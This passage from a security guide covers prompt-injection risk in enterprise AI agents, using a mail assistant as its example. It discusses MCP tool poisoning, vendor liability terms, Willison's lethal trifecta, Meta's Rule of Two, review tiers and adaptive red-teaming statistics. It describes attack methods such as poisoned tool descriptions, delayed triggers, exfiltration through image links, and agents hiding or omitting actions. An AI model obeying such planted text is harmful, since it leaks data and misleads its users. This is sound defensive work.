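| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | This is "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability", and users should vet servers as they would any outside service |

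Only deepset offered a change, promising clearer documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude there is a "structural accountability vacuum", in which those at each layer hold the next responsible.

The vendors have a better case than that phrase suggests. Installing a malicious program is dangerous whatever the framework does. In the experiment, the malicious server ran on the same machine as the agent, and such a program can often read files directly, without manipulating a model. Checking descriptions is also hard. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which looked for suspicious phrases, encoded text and unusual length, caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions. A vendor could reasonably decline to present such a scanner as protection.

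The booking supplier's server runs elsewhere and has no direct access to the company's mail. It can reach the mail only because the framework puts the server's text in the same stream as the mail tools. The company meant to trust the supplier with meetings but has in effect trusted it with the mailbox too. Even an honest supplier may pass on malicious text, since a guest can type anything into a booking. The supplier's server may also be poorly protected. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which about 41% had no authentication, meaning they did not check who was connecting.

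The replies do name someone, so "vacuum" is still the wrong word. Microsoft and deepset leave the choice of servers to the customer. In MCP the "host" is the application that the user sees, so the MCP project's answer also points to whoever built the mail assistant. Shaikh and Montaruli read LangChain's answer as leaving the job to model providers, but the words they quote do not mention model providers. None of the five reports concerned a model, so the replies are not evidence that model providers refuse responsibility, and the Forum accepts that developers have work to do on prompt injection. The fairer complaint is that the vendors leave the job to deployers without giving them the controls to do it. None of the frameworks can limit the length of a description, keep a list of approved descriptions or report that one has changed. The vendors could offer these controls as options without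 vouching for any server.

### What contracts and terms of service cover

Shaikh and Montaruli also state that "no model provider offers an SLA for injection resistance". An SLA (service-level agreement) is a contractual promise of measured performance. They cite no contracts, but the standard terms of two large providers support the claim. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the service "as is" and must judge for themselves whether its output suits their purpose. OpenAI warranted in its May 2025 Services Agreement that the service would conform in all material respects to its documentation, but did not guarantee that it would correct defects. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms, a new version took effect on 1 January 2026, and the copy it checked in July still included the refusal to guarantee corrections.

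The claim therefore holds for the standard terms of those two companies. Shaikh and Montaruli tested models from nine providers, and large customers can negotiate private contracts, so public documents cannot show that no provider makes such a promise. A company of ordinary size should not expect one.

An organisation is also unlikely to recover much money from its supplier after a leak. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost business and lost data. OpenAI's May 2025 terms had a similar cap. A company that pays $20,000 a year for its model and loses a contract worth $500,000 could recover $20,000 at most, and probably nothing, because lost business is excluded.

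Both companies promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but a supplier suing over leaked prices would be making a different kind of claim. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, the customer had to cover OpenAI against claims about the customer's own application, which would include the mail assistant.

Suppliers take even less responsibility for outside tools. Anthropic accepts none for third-party features that a customer uses through its service. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that third-party apps for ChatGPT are "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and that customers use them at their own risk. A customer who adds a custom app must also make sure it complies with OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, which apply to apps that connect through an MCP server. The Forum notes that some developers keep directories of vetted tools. A listing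 may lower the risk of choosing a bad tool, but under terms like these the customer is still responsible for the choice.

Companies that rent a model through a cloud service, as Shaikh and Montaruli did through Amazon Web Services (AWS), are in a similar position. AWS customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless a breach by AWS caused it.

Of its contracts, the company has the best chance of changing the one with the booking supplier, since the supplier is probably small and wants the business. The company should ask for notice before the supplier edits a tool's description or input form, prompt notice of any break-in, and permission to test the connection.

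### What to ask before buying

Standard terms leave the buyer to find out most of what it needs to know. These questions are worth sending to the model provider:

- Which identifier refers to one fixed version of the model, and when will you withdraw that version?
- How often did attackers succeed in your own tests, with which tools connected, and how many tries did they get? A low rate means little if each attacker had one try.
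- Will you tell us before the model's behaviour changes, and at what address?

A supplier's security audit does not show whether its model resists prompt injection. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement offered customers a copy of its latest independent audit once a year, but the audits examined the company's security policies, procedures and controls. A provider can protect its servers very well and still sell a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

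The booking supplier needs different questions:

- Who can change the tool's description, and how do customers hear about it?
- Can text written by outsiders appear in the tool's answers?
- How does the server check who is connecting?

A free framework usually has no sales contact, so engineers have to read its documentation to learn what it treats as trusted. Shaikh and Montaruli found a security policy file for only three of the frameworks, and none of the three covered tool poisoning. Haystack's policy excludes attacks through unchecked outside input and leaves checking that input to the application.

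### Fixing versions and noticing changes

Test results apply only to the versions the company tested. Eight of the 18 model identifiers in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment had no date, so the same name may later refer to an updated model. The company should use a dated identifier where the provider offers one, record it in the inventory, and move to a newer version only after rerunning the attack set against it. Engineers can pin the framework's version in the same way.

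They cannot fix the version of software on somebody else's server, but they can detect some changes to it. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each tool's description and input form when the company first approves the tool. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. The assistant compares fingerprints at the start of each session and refuses the tool if they differ. This avoids the MCP project's objection to notifications, which depend on the server to announce a change. An innocent edit also stops the booking tool from working until the security architect approves the new text. The check would not catch a description that was malicious from the start, or a malicious answer from a tool whose description has not changed.

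Suppliers may not notify customers when a model changes. Anthropic's commercial terms provide for notice of new terms and prices, but not of changes in a model's behaviour. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI would notify customers of a material loss of functionality, but a model that became easier to trick would hardly count. The notice went to the email address on the account, and the customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. A company under such terms needs somebody to read that mailbox and a set of test attacks it can run in less than a week.

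The surest way to notice a change in how often attacks succeed is to run a fixed sample of them every week. With 100 attempts, a change like the one from Mistral Large 2 to Mistral Large 3 would be obvious, because successes would rise from about 22 to about 44. That sample is too small to reliably detect a rise from 2% to 4%, because two successes and four could easily differ by chance. Detecting that rise four times out of five would take about 1,100 attempts on each version.

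### Connecting the booking tool

The company can avoid much of the problem by controlling what the model reads from the supplier. A product engineer writes the description of the booking tool, and the assistant discards the supplier's version. This takes about an hour and removes the route behind most of Shaikh and Montaruli's successful attacks. A small piece of ordinary code between the assistant and the supplier's server passes on only a date, a time and a confirmation number from the supplier's answers. It rejects anything that does not fit those formats, so a guest's comments never reach the model.

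The same code controls outgoing invitations. It accepts a guest's address, a time and a title chosen from a short list, with no field for free text. A model that had read a malicious email could still book a meeting with the attacker, but it could not put a contract in the invitation. Some employees will miss being able to write a note to their guests, and the product manager will have to decide whether to let them type one on a separate screen that the model cannot fill in.

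None of this protects the assistant's own sending tool, which the company wrote and which can still send a contract to any address. The booking supplier's contract and the model provider's terms don't cover that tool, so the company has to restrict it itself.

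## Deciding which AI systems must be reviewed, and when

Before a company can decide which AI systems to review, it has to find out which ones it has. The head of security can block the mail assistant's launch only if he knows it exists. Its product manager will probably tell him, but another department might connect a rented model to a few real mailboxes in an afternoon, call it a pilot and tell nobody.

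### The inventory and the intake form

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends an inventory of both pilots and finished systems that lists each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, and what it can access and do. Pilots belong in the inventory because a stranger's email can reach them as easily as finished systems.

An entry starts with an intake form. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is a ready-made one with seven yes-or-no questions. The first six cover whether the agent has its own identity with narrow credentials, records its actions, lets users oversee critical actions, runs on a model with built-in safeguards, has guardrails in its tools, and screens its inputs and outputs. The last is whether anyone has tested the agent against prompt injection.

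Google offers the questionnaire as a way to start conversations, and it suits that purpose. It would make a poor intake form because all seven questions concern defences. A product manager in a hurry could truthfully tick most of the boxes for the mail assistant, and nobody would learn from her answers that it reads strangers' mail and can write to any address. A better form collects facts about what the system can do:

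- Who answers for the system, and what job does it do?
- Whose words can reach the model, counting attachments, web pages and the answers that tools return?
- What can the system read, and with whose permissions?
- What can it change or send, and which of these actions need nobody's agreement?
- Where does its output appear, and who or what reads it next?
- Which model and outside tools does it use, and does it remember anything between sessions?

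The security architect can check many of the answers against permission records. The question about whose words reach the model needs the most care, because a team may write that its system reads only internal mail even though employees often forward outside messages to each other.

### Controls on credentials and data

People skip forms, so teams should have to register an AI system before it can get the access it needs. The staff who run the mail and file systems can refuse access keys and other credentials to any system without an inventory entry. The company can also hold the only account with the model provider and route every request through one gateway that blocks unrecognised callers. OpenAI recommends a similar gateway for tools, along with a register of approved capabilities, so that a tool does not become part of the company's infrastructure just because an agent found it.

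OpenAI also recommends short-lived credentials, which help keep the inventory up to date. If the mail assistant's credential expires every few hours and the renewal service checks the inventory each time, the assistant stops working soon after its entry lapses.

None of this stops employees from giving tools their own access, as when an accounts clerk lets an outside assistant read her mailbox. Administrators can usually block such access until they approve it, but they cannot easily stop her from pasting an email into a chatbot. Searching for unregistered systems helps somewhat. Microsoft described its September 2026 security updates as helping customers "discover and control local AI agents", which presumably means agents on employees' own computers. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools, so the form has to be short and the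 reply quick.

### The lethal trifecta

A company with dozens of registered systems cannot examine them all in depth, so it should sort them by what they can do. The strength of their defences is harder to use for sorting because it is hard to judge from a form. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

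Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test, of which the Frontier Model Forum's conditions for stealing mail are a special case. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control, and
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

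The last of these covers more than sending mail. A tool that loads an image from the web can leak data, because the image's address can contain the stolen text. A link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way. Willison's example of a system with all three is GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes that revealed the private code.

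According to Willison, vendors fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that he had collected, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. A company that combines tools from several suppliers has no single vendor to do this, so he advises such companies to avoid entirely the combination of capabilities that makes these attacks possible.

### The Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a broader test, which it based partly on Willison's. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

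- it can process untrustworthy inputs,
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and
- it can change state or communicate externally.

A session is a period of work during which the model has access to the same text. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a payment record. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously and needs, at a minimum, human approval of its actions or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

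Meta's main example, Email-Bot, closely resembles the mail assistant. Meta says it could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without sensitive data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A mail assistant is useless without access to the mailbox, so the choice is between limiting whose mail it reads and limiting whom it can write to. Limiting recipients is easier to enforce because ordinary code can check an address against a list.

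Willison's test and Meta's give different answers for an agent that can do damage without leaking data. Suppose the company also runs an invoice agent, which reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with purchase orders and corrects the payment records. It cannot send data out, so it lacks the full trifecta. But text in a forged invoice could lead it to change a supplier's bank details, and the company would then pay the attacker. The agent has all three of Meta's properties. Willison welcomed Meta's rule because his trifecta covers only data theft.

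### Criticisms and gaps

Willison also criticised Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He objected that one pair, untrustworthy input and the ability to change state, can do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without sensitive access could act only where little was at stake, for example in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

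Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule, but the result of applying it now depends heavily on what a company counts as sensitive. For example, an agent that reads customers' complaints and updates a public page about service faults holds no secrets, but an attacker who made it announce a false outage could still cause a few hours of disruption. The company has to decide whether that page is a sensitive system, and the rule gives little guidance.

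Deciding which senders to trust is just as hard. Meta's example of a trustworthy sender for Email-Bot is a close friend, but an attacker can take over a friend's account, and a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message without noticing what it contains.

Counting properties session by session can also miss an attack that spans several sessions. Google warns in *Focus on Agents*, its map of agent risks, that malicious text in an agent's memory can lead to persistent attacks. In one example, an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation opens the front door when the user later says an unrelated word. An agent could take in the text during a session with no sensitive access and act on it in another where it reads nothing untrustworthy, and each session would comply with the rule. Memory that an agent wrote while reading outsiders' text should therefore count as untrustworthy input.

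Neither test covers harm caused by the answer itself. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response. If a supplier hides text in its bid that makes an AI summary favour that bid, the company may choose the wrong supplier even if the AI ran no tools.

Neither test measures how much harm a system could do. An agent with access to the lunch orders and one with access to the payroll can have the same number of properties. OpenAI suggests asking for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before an independent person or system has to make another decision. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, writes that enterprise agents often have all three parts of the trifecta, so a company may need a measure like this to rank the systems at the top of its list.

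### Three levels of review

Meta's properties are the better choice for sorting systems because they cover damage as well as theft. A property should count as absent only if a fixed limit outside the model, such as a list of permitted addresses, removes it. User approval should not lower the count. Meta accepts approval as a way to satisfy its rule, but it also warns that users may approve actions without checking them, so a system that relies on approval still needs testing.

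- A system with all three properties gets a full review. Its team first has to explain why it cannot give one up. The architect and the engineers then model the threats together, the testers attack the system with its real tools, and a senior manager accepts the risk that remains.
- A system with two properties gets a design review. Its safety rests on the missing property, so the architect looks for ways in which the system might have that property after all. The engineers run the company's existing attack set.
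- A system with one property or none needs only registration. The architect checks a sample of these forms every few months to see whether teams are filling them in honestly.

The system may include more than one agent. If one agent writes to a folder that another reads, the architect should count their properties together.

| System | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive access | Changes or sends | Review |
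| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail assistant | Strangers' email | Mailboxes and shared files | Sends mail | Full |
| Invoice agent | Suppliers' invoices | Payment records | Edits payment records | Full |
| Read-only summariser | Documents from outside | Confidential files | Nothing, if its window shows plain text only | Design |
| Public website chatbot | Whatever visitors type | None; it reads published product pages | Nothing | Registration |

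The summariser is the easiest of these to misjudge. It may leak data, even though its team will describe it as harmless because it has no tools for sending or editing. In EchoLeak, the data left when the user's software displayed Copilot's answer. Google treats the display of an agent's output as a critical security boundary for the same reason. The design review should establish whether the summariser's window loads images or shows clickable links. If it does, the engineers can switch both off, or the system can go to full review, which takes more work.

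### Where the review fits in ordinary development

A company that already reviews its software for security can review its AI systems through the same process. Microsoft requires all its development teams to follow its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which has five core phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification and release. Each phase has mandatory checks and approvals. Registering and sorting AI systems fits into the requirements phase, threat modelling into design, testing into verification, and the launch decision into release.

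Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends that teams use the design phase to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions, and to map the points where a person approves an action. It also notes that extra controls make a system slower and more expensive to run, which is a reason to reserve the full set of controls for systems that need it.

In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) extended the SDL to AI, covering threat modelling, monitoring, agent memory, agents' identities and permissions, model release, and ways to shut a system down. Microsoft promised detailed guidance on each topic later. It also argued that security policy fails when teams treat it as a checklist, because AI systems vary too much for fixed requirements. This warning is fair for defences but less so for registration, where a fixed rule is easier to enforce and takes teams little effort to follow.

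*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced SAIF 2.0, an October 2025 update to Google's Secure AI Framework that adds a risk map for agents and three principles. Agents must have well-defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and planning that people can observe. The map assigns all three of its agent controls (user approval, permissions and logging) to "model consumers", which in the mail assistant's case means the company. Google suggests that governance staff complete the self-assessment, discuss the report with technical teams and audit the controls regularly. This guidance is looser than Microsoft's phases, since a team could follow all of it and still launch without anyone's approval.

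OpenAI's August 2026 guide is stricter about expanding an agent's reach than about first launching it. It recommends an "expansion gate", where a team has to document how the agent could fail or be abused before extending its reach.

### Changes that reopen a review

Microsoft observes that model updates, new tools and changes in agents' behaviour outpace traditional review processes. A review done at launch will therefore go out of date, and organisations have to specify in advance which changes require a new one. OpenAI's checklist lists new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments. A wider audience, a replaced model and a changed system prompt (the standing instructions) should also require a new review.

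| Change | Example | What the company redoes | Where it shows up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tool, or more freedom to use an old one | The invoice agent gains the ability to email suppliers | The property count, then the review for that level | Request for a credential or permission |
| New data source | The summariser gains a folder to which suppliers upload files | The property count, then the review for that level | Request for access to the folder |
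| Wider audience | Human resources starts using the mail assistant | The threat model, because the mailboxes now hold staff records | Change to the list of permitted users |
| Replaced model | The engineers switch provider to save money | All attack tests | Change to the assistant's code or settings |
| Changed system prompt | An engineer deletes a sentence about sign-off | The existing attack set | Change to the stored prompt |

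A wider audience is easy to overlook as a reason for review, because the software itself doesn't change. Opening a staff tool to customers has the largest effect, because everything its users type becomes untrusted input.

Suppliers can also make these changes. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that could only read data until an update added an action that writes data. It advises keeping such actions disabled until the connector's owner has reviewed them. If the gateway allows only the actions listed in the register, a new action will not work until somebody adds it to the register.

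### Why a supplier's model update is the hardest to catch

Every change in the table shows up in something the company controls, but a provider can update a model on its own servers without changing its name. No one at the company requests a permission or edits any code. The answers on the intake form are still correct and the system's properties are the same, so the sort puts it at the same level.

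A model update can change how often attacks succeed, even though the assistant may still summarise mail as well as before. If the provider sends no notice, the company can detect the change only through its weekly sample of attacks, and only if the success rate rises a lot. Using a dated model version postpones the problem until the provider withdraws that version. When the provider announces the withdrawal date, the company should schedule a review before then to avoid switching to an untested model in a hurry.

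A model update can affect every system that uses the model. If the inventory records which model each system uses, the company can list the affected systems within minutes and retest those with all three properties first.

Bought products are harder still to track. A vendor may replace the model inside a customer-service package, or add an AI feature to software the company bought years ago, and the company may have no model name to record. Besides asking the vendor the usual questions, the company can run a few of its own attacks against the product every month.

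## Testing a system for prompt injection before launch

The mail assistant has all three of Meta's properties, so it gets a full review, and the testers have to attack it before the company decides whether to launch. Their main result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. To interpret it, the reviewer needs to know what the testers counted as an attempt and as a success, and how hard they tried.

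### Goals and entry points

The testers should begin by writing down what an attacker would want, as events that someone can check afterwards. Nobody can check "the assistant misbehaves", but anyone with access to the mail log can check whether a contract left the company. For the mail assistant, three goals cover most of the danger:

- a supplier contract reaches someone outside the company,
- a colleague receives a message that the employee did not ask the assistant to send, such as a request to change a supplier's bank details,
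- the assistant's summary leaves out or misreports a message.

A misleading summary is easy to overlook because no data leaves the company. In one scenario from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a marketing email led an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user would probably have missed the deadline.

Next, the testers list every place where an outsider's words can reach the model. They can start from the intake form, but it includes only what somebody remembered, so an engineer should also check the text that the software sends to the model. The mail assistant has five entry points: message bodies, subject lines and sender names, attachments, calendar invitations, and shared files that suppliers can edit. The testers should leave the booking tool's answers off the list only after confirming that the company's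 code passes on nothing but a date, a time and a confirmation number.

Three goals and five entry points make 15 combinations. Each needs its own attacks, because a filter that reads message bodies may ignore attachments.

### Fixed attack sets

Running the company's attack set costs little, and because the set is fixed, the company can compare results from month to month. However, the set measures resistance only to known attacks. OpenAI trained an AI model to attack its other models, and its paper on that work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that OpenAI's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

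Test results also depend on which model the attacks originally beat. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers published 95 attacks, all of which beat Qwen and failed on every closed model. A company that runs those 95 against an assistant built on one of the same closed models can expect a success rate near zero and would learn almost nothing from the test.

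### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing what failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the study of 12 published defences that Willison described. Its automated attacks repeatedly write a batch of attack texts, score how close each one came to succeeding, and use the best to write the next batch. In the trial-and-error version, one language model writes the texts and another grades the results from 1 to 10. This version had up to 800 tries in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated workplace and travel tasks.

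These are some of the results for agents that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
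| PromptGuard, a detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard, a detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The adaptive search did better than the fixed attack partly because it had more tries. The fixed attack was a single template, while the search counted as successful if any of its 800 tries worked, though it usually needed fewer than 50. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the template in every scenario, but the search succeeded in 75% of them, so a perfect score against the fixed attack did not predict the adaptive result.

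The researchers gave their attacker more information than an outsider would have. It could see the agent's responses and, where the defence was a detector, the detector's confidence score. Someone who emails the mail assistant sees only any replies it sends. But they could rent access to the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise on it, so testers should assume that an attacker knows the design.

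Zhan, Fang and colleagues found similar results in an earlier, smaller study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tried, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

A short test can also miss weaknesses that a longer attack would expose. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's standing instructions, with ten tries per round. After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had leaked all three. The attacker then continued for up to 500 rounds, and five defences that relied on the model to protect itself each suffered a near-total leak between rounds 39 and 277. Their leak scores stayed close to zero for a long time and then jumped within a single round,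 so a low score early in testing is weak evidence of safety. The study tested only direct injection, and most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

This evidence does not show that every kind of defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because an attack on such a system is bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They note that these systems suit only some tasks.

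### Human testers and competitions

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and an automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. One skilled tester is therefore roughly as good as a well-built automated search, and a less skilled one may be worse.

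Dziemian and colleagues describe a much larger competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. One participant wrote a family of nearly identical texts that presented the conversation to the model as a simulation, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

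A company can't hold a public competition on its internal mail assistant. It can use published results to choose a model and to learn which kinds of attack work, but the success rates need careful interpretation. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when Spotlighting protected it, compared with 28.8% when it had no defence. Spotlighting probably did not make the model that much more vulnerable. Each figure comes from one scenario and from whoever chose to attempt it, and some of those people were presumably more skilled than others.

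### Running the test on the whole assistant

The testers need a copy of the assistant with the same model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and filters as the one that staff will use. The copy should have invented mailboxes and contracts, and the testers also need a company-controlled outside address to use as the attacker's.

Testing the model alone is a poor substitute for testing the whole system. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's published account of its testing (the system card), reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Filters outside the model also affect the results. Dziemian and colleagues asked providers to switch off their filters, so the study's figures describe models without that protection.

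Each test should also last for several turns of conversation, because a test that stops after the first summary would miss planted instructions that wait for a later event, such as the user ending the conversation. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) found that these delayed instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials on nine commercial agents, compared with at most 3% for a plain instruction to act at once.

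### Checking what the assistant did

Testers should not rely on what the assistant reports, since the attacker may have told it to hide what it did. They can put a unique string in each invented contract and search for it in the outgoing mail log and the outside mailbox. To test for unrequested mail, they compare the log with the employee's requests. To test the summary, they check whether it mentions a message they know is in the inbox.

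The attack success rate can vary greatly with the definition of success. In the competition, most scenarios required the attack to cause the harmful action and conceal it in the agent's reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate of 8.5% counts only the attempts that also met the other criteria. If the assistant sends one of the company's contracts to an outsider, the contract has leaked whether or not the assistant mentions it.

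Deep and colleagues' most striking result has a flaw of this kind. The only single defence that worked was a filter in ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks, including runs that combined the filter with other defences. But they counted a leak only if the reply contained such text, so a reply that spelled a secret backwards could have passed the filter without being counted. The result shows that the filter stops exact copies, which is useful but much less than the researchers claim. The company's testers should search for encoded and translated versions of their strings, and read a sample of the transcripts.

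Reading transcripts matters more when attacks are automated, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving the goal. Nasr and colleagues found one that did this by repeating a phrase until the model was likely to echo it. They checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

### The cost to normal work

Testers also need to run ordinary tasks, with and without the defences, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass all of these tests. In Nasr and colleagues' results, PIGuard was the hardest defence to beat, but agents that used it completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. *Gandalf the Red*, which draws on 279,000 attacks collected through a public game, proposes a way to weigh security against inconvenience to legitimate users.

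The ordinary tasks for the mail assistant should include harmless messages that contain instructions, such as a customer's request to forward an invoice to the right department. A defence that treats these as attacks will annoy staff every day. Running about 200 tasks on each version would detect a fall in completion from 90% to 80% four times out of five.

### The arithmetic of success rates

If each injection attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, that chance is about 63%. An attacker can easily email 100 employees, so a 1% success rate is not reassuring.

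If no attempt succeeds in a test, the success probability p could still be above zero. Testers usually report a 95% upper bound, the value of p at which a test with no successes would happen only 5% of the time. For n independent attempts, the bound is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With 300 attempts, it is about 1%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.

The upper bound depends on the runs being independent. If testers run each of ten attack texts 30 times, the repeats are useful because a text's result can vary, but the thirtieth run gives little information about texts that nobody has tried. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per text and ρ measures how similar the results for one text are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 19 independent ones,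 and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%. If every text always gives the same result, the 300 runs count as only ten, and the bound is 26%.

Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", in which the agent can act without asking the user each time. Willison quotes the result that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, these were 72 scenarios run ten times each. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts are treated as independent, but about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are counted.

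In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same product running Claude Opus 5. Crosley reports that it worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warned against reading such small samples as a general rate. With three successes in five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, though even 15% is far above 4%.

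The two results are consistent. An upper bound assumes that the attacker picks at random from attacks like those in the test. Rehberger looked for a text that worked, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time. No number of clean runs on a fixed set of attacks puts a limit on what such an attacker can achieve. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

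### Success rates in developers' system cards

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. Anthropic has done so for several models, using tests by the security firm Gray Swan, which also ran the competition. The figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes the system card.

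| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% with 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, the same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same benchmark | Not given | 20.0% with 15 |

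Only results from the shared benchmark can be compared with one another. Even with its safeguards on, Opus 4.6 failed 57.1% of the time after 200 attempts on the graphical interface.

These figures also show why a reviewer can't simply apply the formula to a one-attempt rate. For Opus 4.5, independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because 4.7% is an average over scenarios that vary widely in difficulty. An attack may succeed within a few attempts in an easy scenario and never succeed in a very hard one, so further attempts add less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. Measuring success at several numbers of attempts is more reliable.

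Part of the improvement in Opus 5 may come from the product around it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A company that uses the model in its own mail assistant may not get the same safeguards. Even if every scenario is independent, zero successes out of 129 leaves an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate at 95% confidence.

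Customers of other developers may have less information. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on its connectors, and that Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Both figures are averages over the tracker's scenarios, which may differ from the customer's own.

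Headline rates can also use different denominators. Zou's talk about an earlier Gray Swan competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives both a 100% success rate and a rate of one violation in every 25 chats. The 100% figure presumably means that participants broke every agent at least once. In the later competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Reviewers should ask for both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack.

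### A test plan for the mail assistant

The company wants to compare a version of the assistant that can send mail to any address with one in which ordinary code allows mail only to colleagues and approved outside contacts. The test lead plans four pieces of work on each version.

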